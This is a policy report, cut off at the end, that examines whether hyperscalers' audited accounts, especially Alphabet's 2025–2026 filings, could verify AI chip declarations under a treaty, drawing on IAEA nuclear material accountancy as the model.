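# Company accounts and asset registers as evidence of AI compute holdings

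## Compute declarations and the case for using company accounts

A compute declaration is a formal statement in which a company or a state lists the AI chips it holds, so that others can check the list. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for AI work, such as an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU), a Google Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) or a Huawei Ascend. Most proposals for limiting or monitoring advanced AI by treaty would need such declarations. Hyperscalers, the companies that run data centers at the largest scale, hold much of the hardware that would be declared. They are mainly Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. These companies already keep detailed records of the equipment they buy, and outside auditors examine those records every year, so a declaration could in principle be based on them.

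### Why an agreement would count chips

AI development needs data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. Chips are easier to control than the other inputs, because datasets and algorithms take up almost no physical space and skilled people also do other work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty relies on the fact that AI chips are expensive and specialized, and that frontier development takes thousands of them. It bans any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a chip performs) and any concentration of chips above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities.

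H100-equivalents measure any chip's computing power in terms of the Nvidia H100, a widely used model. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to the same authors, and fill two ordinary servers. A declaration under that treaty would therefore have to be accurate even for very small amounts of hardware.

Chips are a better unit to count than buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that the world has tens of thousands of data centers and that only a small fraction are likely to hold AI chips. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several distant sites. Chips, however, come from a handful of manufacturers.

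### What a declaration would state

Scher and Thiergart describe a registry in which owners report the chips they own and their locations, and update the entry whenever a chip changes hands. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) counts 80 of Google's TPU v5e chips as just under 16 H100-equivalents, and 17 of its TPU v6e chips as about the same. A thousand TPUs could therefore mean roughly 200 H100-equivalents or more than 900, so a usable declaration has to give the chip model as well as the number, owner, location and date.

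A compute declaration has to be both correct, meaning the chips on it are as described, and complete, meaning no chips are missing from it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, base their framework on this distinction, which comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civil nuclear programs. For a simple cap on how much compute anyone may own, Baker and colleagues think a verifier could ask for declarations of ownership and then check only that no large undeclared clusters exist. That makes sense, since a company under a cap has a reason to leave chips out of its declaration but gains nothing by claiming chips it does not have.

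Declarations would matter most when an agreement starts. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect most existing capacity to enter a control regime through declarations, with detection used to find undeclared capacity. Their figures for the existing stock come from *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China without naming owners, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown holders.

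### Chips that nobody sells

Outsiders can often compare two sets of accounts for Nvidia chips, because the seller records revenue and the buyer records spending. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe customers who buy from Nvidia directly, from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, or through distributors who supply a scattered network of resellers. Each sale along the way should still leave an invoice with someone. For an early estimate of compute holdings, Epoch AI compared Bloomberg's figures for large technology companies' spending on Nvidia products with Nvidia's regulatory filings.

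Epoch AI had no such pair of figures for Google's TPUs, so it relied on reports about TPU manufacturing and the growth of Google's clusters. Google designs the TPU, pays other firms to make it, and installs it in its own data centers. A TPU used this way has no retail price, and no customer has a record of buying it. Google's accounts record what the company paid to have the chip made, which may be well below the market price of a comparable chip.

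Such in-house compute, meaning capacity that an AI developer owns and operates itself, includes the largest known holding in the world. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, and that TPUs accounted for its lead. Google's holding is also one of the hardest to count from outside, which makes its accounts especially worth examining.

### One server in the books

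Suppose a company buys one server with eight H100s. Rahman prices an H100 at $25,000 and assumes a finished server costs 1.64 times as much as its chips. The server would therefore cost 8 × $25,000 × 1.64, or $328,000.

The supplier sends an invoice listing the model, quantity, price and often the serial number. The buyer's staff match the invoice to the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record before paying. Because the server will run for years, the accountants record it as an asset instead of charging the whole $328,000 against that year's profit. This spending is capital expenditure, or capex, and the company publishes the year's total in its cash flow statement, typically on a line called "purchases of property and equipment".

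The company records the server in its fixed-asset register, a list of every long-lived asset it owns. A typical entry gives the asset's number, description, location, cost and in-service date. Until the server goes into service, accountants record its cost in a separate category for assets under construction or awaiting installation.

The company then depreciates the server, spreading its cost over a chosen number of years, called its useful life. With a useful life of six years and equal yearly charges, depreciation reduces the company's profit by about $54,667 a year. The depreciation schedule lists these charges for each asset or class of assets. After two years, the server's net value in the books is $218,667, which is its original cost of $328,000 less $109,333 of accumulated depreciation. After six years, the net value is zero.

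Depreciation reduces the net value of a server with eight H100s every year, even if the server still has all eight and is running at full capacity. Anyone who wants to count chips from accounts therefore needs the original cost of the equipment the company still holds, not the net value shown on the face of the balance sheet.

At the end of the year, the accountants add up the register by class and publish the totals in the property and equipment note, a table at the back of the financial statements that shows the cost and accumulated depreciation of each class of asset. An outside accounting firm then issues an audit opinion, a signed judgment on whether the statements as a whole are free of errors big enough to matter to investors, but the firm does not vouch for any particular server.

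Detail is lost between the invoice and the published accounts. The invoice lists eight H100s, but the register may have one line for the server or one for a whole rack. The published note includes the server's $328,000 in a total of many billions, which can also cover network equipment and servers without AI chips. Installation costs make the chips harder still to identify. Rahman adds 23 percent for turning servers into a working cluster, which brings the cost to about $403,000, only half of which is for the chips.

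### What the books have going for them

The main advantage of company accounts is probably that they predate any treaty. Scher and Thiergart write that, to their knowledge, nobody has centrally tracked the millions of AI chips already in existence. But the companies that bought those chips recorded them at the time, for reasons that had nothing to do with arms control. A company that wanted to hide 50,000 chips on the day a treaty came into force would have to make its declaration fit ledgers, tax returns and audited statements from years when it had no motive to leave chips out, which is much harder than inventing a false inventory from scratch.

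Company accounts can also reveal clusters that are too small for satellites to find reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find AI facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that below this size a data center's cooling equipment begins to look like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A cluster of 1,000 H100s still costs about $50 million at Rahman's prices. A small firm would find it hard to explain a gap of that size in its accounts, but at a hyperscaler, an auditor looking for mistakes that would sway investors might reasonably ignore it.

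As Avellar and Grunewald observe, inspectors can confirm that the right chips are in a building only if they have a record of which chips should be there. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, already requires foreign data center operators in its Data Center Validated End User program to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. A declaration tied to company books would extend this practice.

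### How verification researchers rate financial evidence

Researchers studying how to verify AI agreements have discussed money only briefly. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals and found that two of them included financial intelligence.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, monitor payments to known chipmakers, and compare the results with customs data. Wasil, Reed and colleagues include this method because a government can use it on its own, without permission from the country it suspects. As a precedent, they cite the US Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which collects reports of suspicious transactions from banks. One such report led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. They also note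 that buyers could avoid detection by using shell companies.

Scher and Thiergart reason that a covert AI project might leave a substantial money trail because AI projects are so expensive. They rate looking for such a trail as highly feasible and ready in under a year. "High" in their scheme means that they know of no major technological hurdle, and all their estimates assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. They call these assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings. The rating covers how soon governments could start looking, but not how often they would find anything.

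Baker and colleagues are less optimistic about financial audits, which they define as checking documents to see whether an organization's cash flows add up. They list audits among 15 supplementary mechanisms, which either look too limited in scope to complete any part of the verification task or could clearly be evaded by a cheat even when inspectors do everything right. Audits are vulnerable to forgery, though they think forgery would be harder in a company where employees can safely report it. The label is less critical than it sounds, because satellite images and on-site searches for undeclared clusters are in the same group. They think even a mechanism that a cheat can evade has some use, since the effort of evading it may trigger a more reliable one.

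Rahman, also at MIRI, is the most confident of the four. The paper models a developer who splits a banned training run across many small sites to keep each one under the reporting threshold. Matching the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, would take 625 such sites and about $441 million of hardware. Rahman argues that it is easy to detect private entities in market economies buying on this scale, much as bank regulators catch people who split cash deposits to stay under a reporting limit. The governing body could then audit the organizations it suspected. This argument relies on the analogy, with no example of a chip buyer being caught, and it weakens quickly at smaller sizes. By the paper's figures, a developer could break the 10^24 limit in the treaty draft with $1.6 million of hardware, and many ordinary businesses spend that much on equipment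 without attracting notice.

Avellar and Grunewald, writing about export controls rather than treaties, rate the effectiveness of checking export paperwork as low. They expect it to work only against actors of low to moderate sophistication, because documents can be false and corporate structures opaque.

Rahman and Baker and colleagues disagree less than their ratings suggest, and both can be right, because they have different kinds of cheater in mind. Rahman's claim is explicitly about private companies in market economies. Baker and colleagues want methods that work against a state determined to conceal, which could press its chipmakers, its cloud companies and presumably its auditors to tell the same story. To falsify its fixed-asset register, Alphabet would need its staff, suppliers and outside audit firm to stay silent, and all of them are exposed to American securities law. A government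 that controls the company, the bank and the auditor does not face that obstacle, and this difference will matter a great deal when comparing American and Chinese declarations.

They also mostly concern what spending can reveal about purchases that somebody wants to hide. Checking a declaration is a different problem, because it means working out a number of chips from the accounts. Suppose a company declares 500,000 chips. An analyst could confirm from its capex that it spent enough to buy that many. This would corroborate the declaration, but only weakly, since the same spending might have bought 600,000. To anchor the declaration, each declared chip would have to trace to an entry in the asset register, the register would have to add up to the audited total, and the company would have to explain any remainder, roughly as a nuclear operator must explain material missing from its balance.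 Can company accounts anchor a declaration in this way, or only corroborate it?

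## How nuclear material accountancy works

In nuclear material accountancy, the operator of a nuclear plant records the weight of uranium or plutonium that it holds, that arrives and that leaves, and periodically measures everything on site to check the records. Its government sends the figures to the IAEA, whose inspectors take their own measurements. These checks, called safeguards, are meant to show that nobody is turning civil nuclear material into weapons. The first comprehensive safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty date from 1972. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements of some kind in force in June 2025.

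The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) explains nuclear material accountancy by comparing a nuclear plant with a bank. A bank has vaults and guards to stop robbers, but they are little use against its own staff. To detect theft by staff, the bank has to compare the money it holds with the amount in its records. This comparison comes too late to prevent a theft, but it reveals a loss no matter who took the money or how, provided nobody has tampered with the records. The government's nuclear inspectors correspond to the bank's internal auditors, and the IAEA to its outside auditors.

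### From the plant's books to the inspectors

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the treaty must set up a national system to account for its nuclear material. The handbook describes a government authority, independent of anyone who runs or promotes nuclear power, that licenses holders of nuclear material, sets their accounting rules and inspects them. The state, not the plant operator, is responsible to the IAEA for the figures.

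The state then declares what it has in an initial report, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The report lists all the nuclear material under the agreement, even material in stored waste or in non-nuclear uses. It is the closest nuclear counterpart to a compute declaration on the first day of a treaty, and every later balance builds on it.

Operators account for nuclear material within material balance areas. Each area is a place, usually one whole plant, where the operator can measure everything inside and everything that crosses the boundary. The operator reports movements across the boundary but not those within it. For a plant that makes reactor fuel, the handbook suggests three areas: a store for incoming material, the process line, and a store for the finished product. Balancing the process line separately from the large stocks in the two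 stores makes a loss on the line easier to notice.

The unit of account is the batch, an amount of material with one description and one set of measurements. When a batch enters or leaves the area, or nuclear reactions change what is in it, the operator records the change. The state must send the IAEA an inventory change report within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change occurred. There is a separate code for each type of change, such as an import, an export, waste disposal, an accidental loss or the production of plutonium in a reactor. The operator keeps source documents for every entry, such as weighing records, laboratory results and signed delivery receipts. The entries add up to the book inventory, which is the amount that should be in the area on a given date.

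The operator takes a physical inventory, typically once a year. According to *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014), this takes about a week at a large plant because staff have to clean out the equipment, measure what they find and sort out anomalies. Within 30 days the state sends the IAEA a list of every batch present and a report comparing the total with the book inventory.

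IAEA inspectors trace entries in the plant's books back to the source documents and compare the books with the state's reports. They also count and weigh items, measure their radiation and take samples for laboratory analysis. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

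Inspectors cannot measure everything, so they draw random samples. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) gives a formula for the number of items to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Inspectors can calculate how many items to check with the formula n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of items in the store, D is the number a thief would have to empty to get enough material for a bomb, and β is the chance that the sample misses all the emptied items. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and the inspectors want a 90 percent chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg. The thief would have to empty four cans, so the inspectors must check 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)), or 88 cans. For a 50 percent chance, they would need to check 32. This assumes that the thief empties whole cans. If the thief took a little from every can instead, none would be empty, and the inspectors would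 need much more precise measurements to detect the loss.

### The balance equation and measurement error

After the physical inventory, the operator closes the balance:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the amount that should be in the area minus the amount the operator found there. Receipts include any other increase, such as plutonium produced in a reactor, and shipments include any other decrease, such as measured waste. A positive MUF means that some material seems to be missing, and a negative MUF means that the operator found more than expected.

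At a plant that handles only whole items, such as fuel assemblies at a power reactor, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. Any other result means that someone has made a mistake or an item is missing. Bulk-handling plants, which handle powders, liquids or gases, rarely get zero even when everyone is honest, because no measurement is exact and some material sticks to the equipment. AI chips are like fuel assemblies in that they can be counted as whole items, so a count can be wrong through carelessness or fraud but not through measurement error.

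A hypothetical plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 980 kg and ends the year with 314 kg. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 300 + 1,000 − 980 − 314, or 6 kg.

Whether 6 kg is worrying depends on the standard deviation of MUF, which is how far measurement error alone would typically push it from zero. Suppose each of the four quantities has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2.5 kg. Their variances add, so the standard deviation of MUF is √(4 × 2.5²), or 5 kg. That is about 0.5 percent of the plutonium passing through the plant in a year, which is the accuracy the IAEA glossary lists as achievable at plants of this type.

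The usual test is whether MUF lies within two or three standard deviations of zero. With two, the limits for this plant are plus or minus 10 kg, and measurement error alone would push MUF outside them about 5 percent of the time. With three, the limits are plus or minus 15 kg, and such false alarms fall to about 0.3 percent. A MUF of 6 kg is therefore not statistically distinguishable from zero. A MUF of 12 kg would fail only the 10 kg test, and 16 kg would fail both.

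The operator supplies all four numbers in the equation, which is a serious weakness. A dishonest operator could remove 8 kg of plutonium and still record a closing inventory of 314 kg. MUF would stay at 6 kg, and only an inspector who measured the right container could discover the theft. The operator could instead record the true, lower closing inventory and hope that the loss passes for measurement error. The glossary treats these as separate methods of concealment. The statistical test on MUF can expose the second method, but inspectors need independent measurements to detect the first because the records are false.

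### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA decides how large a loss matters by considering what it takes to make a weapon, because statistics alone cannot settle the question. Its threshold, called a significant quantity, is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency also estimates how long it would take to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming the necessary facilities are ready and tested.

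| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as other unirradiated material, 1–3 months in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same as for plutonium |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium | 3–12 months |

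The conversion times determine how quickly the IAEA needs to notice a loss. For plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor, Kuperman and colleagues give the goal as detection within one month of an abrupt removal, or within one year of the start of a gradual one. An annual inventory cannot meet a one-month goal, so inspectors also check the stock between inventories.

The invented plant would probably miss a loss at the 8 kg threshold. If someone removed 8 kg, MUF would exceed the 10 kg limit only about 34 percent of the time, and the 15 kg limit about 8 percent of the time. The IAEA's outside advisers recommend a detection probability of at least 90 to 95 percent, with false alarms below 5 percent. To keep false alarms at 5 percent in a test for losses alone, the limit has to be 1.65 standard deviations above zero. For inspectors to catch a loss 95 percent of the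 time, it must be another 1.65 standard deviations above that limit, so the smallest loss they can reliably detect is about 3.3 standard deviations. To detect 8 kg, the plant would have to reduce its standard deviation from 5 kg to 2.4 kg.

Even good accounts become much less useful when inspectors can no longer measure the material. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent before the American and Israeli attacks on the country. If all of it was at 60 percent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported in late June that Iran had not told the agency how much of its enriched uranium had survived or where it was. The IAEA therefore had no closing inventory to compare with its opening inventory.

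### A plant too large for its own balance

Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant was designed to extract plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Spent fuel is about 1 percent plutonium, so roughly 8,000 kg would pass through the plant annually. The IAEA's expected error for closing the balance at a plant of this type is 1 percent, or 80 kg, which is ten significant quantities. Multiplying by 3.3 gives about 264 kg, the amount that would have to go missing in a year for the annual balance to have a 95 percent chance of revealing the loss. Kuperman and colleagues put the figure for a plant of this size at 246 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs.

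Kuperman and colleagues want no more such plants until safeguards improve, but they are not the only source of evidence for the problem. They take the 80 kg calculation from Shirley Johnson, who used to run the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho. The IAEA's own goals also reflected the problem. Until the mid-1980s, the agency aimed to detect the loss of either 8 kg or 3.3 percent of a reprocessing plant's yearly plutonium, whichever was larger, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress. Kuperman and colleagues object that this fitted the standard to what the instruments could do. Their objection seems fair, though a stricter goal that nobody could meet would not have protected any plutonium either.

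Besides the annual balance, the agency uses seals and cameras, checks that the plant matches its declared design, and at some plants receives data often enough to draw up a balance every few days or weeks. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that judging safeguards by measurement precision alone underestimates them, but it found it very hard to quantify how much the other methods contribute.

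Explaining a large MUF can take years. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, MUF had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. Plutonium had stuck inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle it, and the operator could not measure it there precisely enough to rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The operator refused the IAEA's request to cut the gloveboxes open until an advocacy group made the discrepancy public. It then spent $100 million on removing, cleaning and replacing gloveboxes. More than two years after the disclosure, the operator announced that MUF was below 10 kg, which could still exceed the significant quantity of 8 kg.

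### Comparing the sender with the receiver

When material moves from one plant to another, both can measure it. The receiver first enters the sender's figure in its books, then reports a shipper-receiver difference if its own measurement differs. In the glossary's example, the sender declares 100 kg in a drum and the receiver measures 95 kg, a difference of 5 kg. The IAEA checks whether measurement error could explain these differences, as it does with MUF. It also adds them up over several years, because a thief might take a little from each shipment. Separately, it matches shipments with receipts, much as an analyst might match Nvidia's sales with its customers' purchases.

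A shipper-receiver difference gave the first sign of a leak at THORP, a British reprocessing plant, in 2005. Over about eight months, a pipe had spilled solution containing some 190 kg of plutonium, nearly 24 significant quantities. The plant's safety detectors, several of which were broken, had not raised the alarm. The nuclear accounting staff noticed the difference in March, and the company found the leak a month later. The accounts revealed the loss many months too late to meet a one-month detection deadline.

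### Correct and complete declarations

The balance equation can test whether a state's declaration is correct, but not whether it is complete. Suppose a government keeps 40 kg of plutonium in a building that the IAEA does not know about. That plutonium is not in the opening inventory, the receipts, the shipments or the closing inventory, so it has no effect on MUF, and the accounts of every declared plant could still balance.

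Before 1991, Iraq ran a nuclear weapon program of this kind. The Office of Technology Assessment describes it as a massive, covert program that ran in parallel with activities Iraq had declared and the IAEA inspected. Some of it was close to the inspected sites. The accounts of the declared material did not reveal the program, and the world learned its extent only after the Gulf War. Iraq had also secretly irradiated undeclared uranium in a research reactor that the agency knew about, and extracted about 3 grams of plutonium from it. The amount was trivial, but the case shows that undeclared material can pass through a declared site.

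An opening inventory can be incomplete too. In 1992, IAEA investigators found that North Korea was hiding how much nuclear material it had produced. An inventory of the chips already in use when an agreement began could be incomplete in the same way.

After Iraq, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text its board approved in 1997. States that accept it must report on uranium mines, material exempt from ordinary safeguards and some kinds of waste. The protocol also gives inspectors access to undeclared locations and authority to investigate inconsistencies in a state's declarations, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Very little of this is accountancy, and the information on mines does not require detailed accounts, according to the IAEA handbook. The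 agency looks for missing entries mainly by gathering other information and visiting more places.

In August 2012, the IAEA reported that it could still verify that Iran had not diverted the nuclear material at its declared sites. But it could give no credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared material, because Iran was not implementing the Additional Protocol or otherwise cooperating as needed. In 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment had judged that ruling out hidden facilities was probably more important than small improvements at declared ones. The office expected success to depend heavily on governments sharing their intelligence with the IAEA.

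### Six properties of an anchor

Nuclear accounts can provide a basis for checking at least the correctness of a declaration because they combine six properties. Company accounts would need the same properties, or good substitutes, to do this for AI chips.

1. The accounts use a physical unit. Operators record grams of uranium and plutonium, which are the things the treaty restricts, and the price of the material plays no part.
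2. The balance is closed. Opening inventory, receipts, shipments and closing inventory have to agree, and the operator must explain any difference too large for measurement error.
3. Measurement is independent. Inspectors who work for neither the plant nor its government examine the material itself as well as the paperwork.
4. Each account has a defined boundary. The operator measures whatever crosses it, so material that leaves one area should turn up in another.
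5. The threshold is tied to harm. A significant quantity reflects what a bomb requires, whereas a financial auditor's threshold reflects what would matter to investors. Even at Rokkasho, where the balance cannot detect 8 kg, the threshold makes it possible to calculate how far short it falls.
6. There is a deadline. States have 30 days to report, and inspectors aim to detect a loss before anyone could turn the material into a weapon.

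## What US hyperscalers' filings say about their data centers

US-listed companies file an annual report (Form 10-K) and three quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) each year. An outsider checking a hyperscaler's compute declaration has to start from these reports, because the fixed-asset register behind them is private. The reports cover almost everything the company spends on its own data centers, but they use so few asset classes that the cost of AI chips is never listed separately. Alphabet's reports show how close the published figures come to revealing that cost.

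### Capital expenditure

Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the $24.0 billion it spent a year earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports spending of $27.9 billion, $35.7 billion and $44.9 billion in the three quarters between. The company expects to spend about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027, according to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*.

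These totals include offices and land as well as computers. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter ended June 30 describes capex only as "primarily" investment in technical infrastructure, the company's term for servers, network equipment, and data center land and buildings.

Capex also records payments, which can come well after deliveries. On June 30, 2026, Alphabet's books included $29.1 billion of property and equipment that it had not yet paid for, up from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Its $80.6 billion of capex in the first half of the year therefore leaves out equipment that had arrived but was still unpaid.

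### The property and equipment note

The property and equipment note is more useful than capex for checking a declaration, because it covers what the company holds and not only what it has just bought. Alphabet's note gives these figures, in billions of dollars:

| | December 31, 2025 | June 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical infrastructure | 203.7 | 247.2 |
| Office space | 48.3 | 50.6 |
| Corporate and other assets | 14.5 | 6.5 |
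| Total in service, at cost | 266.5 | 304.3 |
| Less accumulated depreciation | 98.5 | 105.9 |
| Plus assets not yet in service | 78.6 | 122.8 |
| Net property and equipment | 246.6 | 321.2 |

Alphabet reports its classes of assets in service at original cost, which is the figure needed for a chip count. It gives accumulated depreciation only as a single total, so outsiders can't calculate the net value of technical infrastructure alone.

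Alphabet adds in a footnote to the table that servers and network equipment made up approximately 60 percent of technical infrastructure on both dates. That comes to about $122 billion at the end of 2025 and $148 billion six months later. This is the closest the note comes to a separate figure for Google's AI chips, but it also includes storage servers, ordinary processors and network switches.

The word "approximately" matters at this scale, because one percentage point of technical infrastructure was worth about $2.5 billion in June, enough to buy roughly 60,000 H100s in finished servers at Rahman's prices. The rounding makes estimates of growth even less reliable. At face value, the two figures imply that servers and network equipment in service grew by $26 billion in half a year. The growth was $35 billion if the true share was 58 percent in December and 62 percent in June, and $17 billion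 if those shares were reversed.

An asset class can also shrink without any equipment leaving the company. "Corporate and other assets" fell by $8 billion in the first half of 2026, probably because Alphabet agreed to move GFiber, its internet service business, into a new entity. Alphabet reclassified $7.1 billion of GFiber's property as held for sale, which moved it from this note to elsewhere on the balance sheet.

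### Assets not yet in service

Assets not yet in service are the fastest-growing line in the table and the least informative. They rose by $44 billion in six months to $122.8 billion, or 29 percent of the cost of all assets in the table. Alphabet says they are mainly technical infrastructure under construction or assembly, and that months or years can pass between purchase and use. It does not divide them into buildings and servers.

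A treaty would have to count a TPU that is in a crate or in a rack waiting for power, since the owner could switch it on later. Including such equipment, the cost of Alphabet's servers and network equipment on June 30 was between $148 billion, if none of the unfinished assets were servers, and $271 billion, or 1.8 times as much, if all of them were. The true figure must be below the top of this range because Alphabet is putting up many buildings, but an outsider cannot tell how far below.

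### Trying to close the balance

Alphabet's June report contains enough to attempt a nuclear-style balance in dollars, using net property and equipment:

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Opening balance, December 31, 2025 | 246.6 |
| Cash purchases | + 80.6 |
| Property acquired with Intersect, an energy developer | + 5.1 |
| New finance leases | + 0.9 |
| Increase in accrued purchases | + 7.3 |
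| Depreciation | − 13.6 |
| GFiber property moved to held for sale | − 7.1 |
| Calculated closing balance | 319.8 |
| Reported closing balance, June 30, 2026 | 321.2 |

The reported balance is $1.4 billion higher than the calculated one, a difference of less than half a percent. In nuclear accountancy, this would be a negative value for "material unaccounted for" (MUF).

The close agreement is probably partly a coincidence. Alphabet's accounts payable, the bills it owes to suppliers, rose by $8.1 billion over the same period, and its cash flow statement attributes only $2.1 billion of the increase to day-to-day operations. Much of the rest is probably unpaid equipment bills, which belong among the additions. In that case, other movements of several billion dollars must have offset them, such as retired servers, sales of equipment or changes in exchange rates. The report doesn't list any of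 these separately. International accounting standards require companies to publish a reconciliation of this kind for each class of property, but American rules do not.

Even a perfect balance would show only that Alphabet's dollar totals were consistent with one another. It could not identify the types of chip a company held, because swapping one type for another of the same cost would leave the balance unchanged.

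### Chips for sale and chips on order

Google now sells some of its TPUs as complete systems, and Alphabet first recorded revenue from these sales in the second quarter of 2026. TPU systems awaiting sale count as inventory rather than property and equipment. Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $10.0 billion in June and $13.3 billion in September. Rijo points out that Alphabet's third-quarter results contain no explanation for the increase. Inventory also includes Pixel phones, loose components and half-built systems, and Alphabet does not publish a breakdown.

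A compute declaration based only on the property note would miss these chips, although Google holds them and could presumably install them in its own data centers. Once a customer takes delivery, the chips should appear in the customer's books instead. A verifier could then compare Google's accounts with the buyer's for the TPUs it sells, as analysts already do for Nvidia chips.

Purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy goods, cover spending further in the future. The notes to the financial statements in Alphabet's June report list $707.0 billion of fixed or guaranteed commitments under contracts with more than a year left, mostly for long-term supply of components. Management's discussion, a commentary that accompanies the statements, gives a total of $811.0 billion, which also includes open purchase orders. Both totals include video licenses and electricity, and neither separates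 components for Google's own data centers from components for the TPU systems it will sell.

These figures are hard to compare over time. The *Commitments and Contingencies* note in the 2025 annual report listed only $7.7 billion of purchase commitments, all for content licenses. Six months later the same note also covered supply and energy contracts, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the increase came from new orders. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports $924.4 billion of purchase commitments for September 30. Commitments rose by $113 billion in three months if that figure continues the broader June measure, or by $217 billion if it continues the narrower one. Commitments on this scale still give a verifier early warning that a lot of hardware is coming, which neither capex nor the property note can do.

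Alphabet also rents capacity. It describes "significant leasing arrangements with third party operators" in the *Risk Factors* section of its 2025 annual report, and by September 2026 it had signed $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that had not yet begun.

### Where the assets are

At the end of 2025, Alphabet had $195.3 billion of long-lived assets in the United States and $66.5 billion abroad. By June 30, 2026, the figures were $260.0 billion and $79.0 billion, so the American share had risen from 75 to 77 percent.

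The June report gives no more detail on location than this. It would be of little use to a treaty between states, because "International" combines every country other than the United States into one number. The totals also include offices, unfinished buildings and the value of some leases. Because they are net of depreciation, they understate how much equipment is running in countries where Google's servers are old.

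### What executives add on earnings calls

Executives often give analysts a finer breakdown on the conference call that follows each set of results. On the call for the second quarter of 2026, they said about 60 percent of the quarter's technical infrastructure spending went to servers and 40 percent to data centers and networking equipment. Applying the server share to all $44.9 billion of capex would give about $27 billion, but the actual figure would be somewhat lower because capex also includes offices and other spending.

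The figure from the call is the share of one quarter's spending that went on servers alone. The 60 percent in the property note is the share of everything in service, bought over many years, that is servers or network equipment. The two figures could move in opposite directions.

Even professional readers differ over what the figure from the call covers. S&P Global (2026) reports the same 60/40 split as a division of planned spending, alongside Alphabet's forecast of $195 billion to $205 billion for the year. On that reading, servers would take between $117 billion and $123 billion in 2026. An audited note would settle the matter because, unlike a spoken remark, it has to state what it measures and on what date.

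Calls also deserve less weight because no auditor examines the remarks. Alphabet says the transcript of its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) is for the convenience of investors only, and in its *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) it disclaimed any obligation to update its forward-looking statements. Executives also choose what to break down and when. In October 2026, finance chief Anat Ashkenazi said that more detail on capex would come in the fourth quarter, Gerut reports.

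The 60/40 split is still probably an honest approximation, because American securities law punishes executives who mislead investors, whether on a call or in a filing. The split is reasonable to use in an estimate, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty declaration.

### How the other hyperscalers label the same assets

Each company chooses its own asset classes. The labels in this table come from annual reports for fiscal 2024, except Alphabet's, which come from its June 2026 report.

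| Company | Fiscal year ends | Capex line | Class that holds servers | Does it isolate servers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | December 31 | Purchases of property and equipment | Technical infrastructure | No, but a footnote gives an approximate share for servers and network equipment |
| Microsoft | June 30 | Additions to property and equipment | Computer equipment and software | No, the class includes software |
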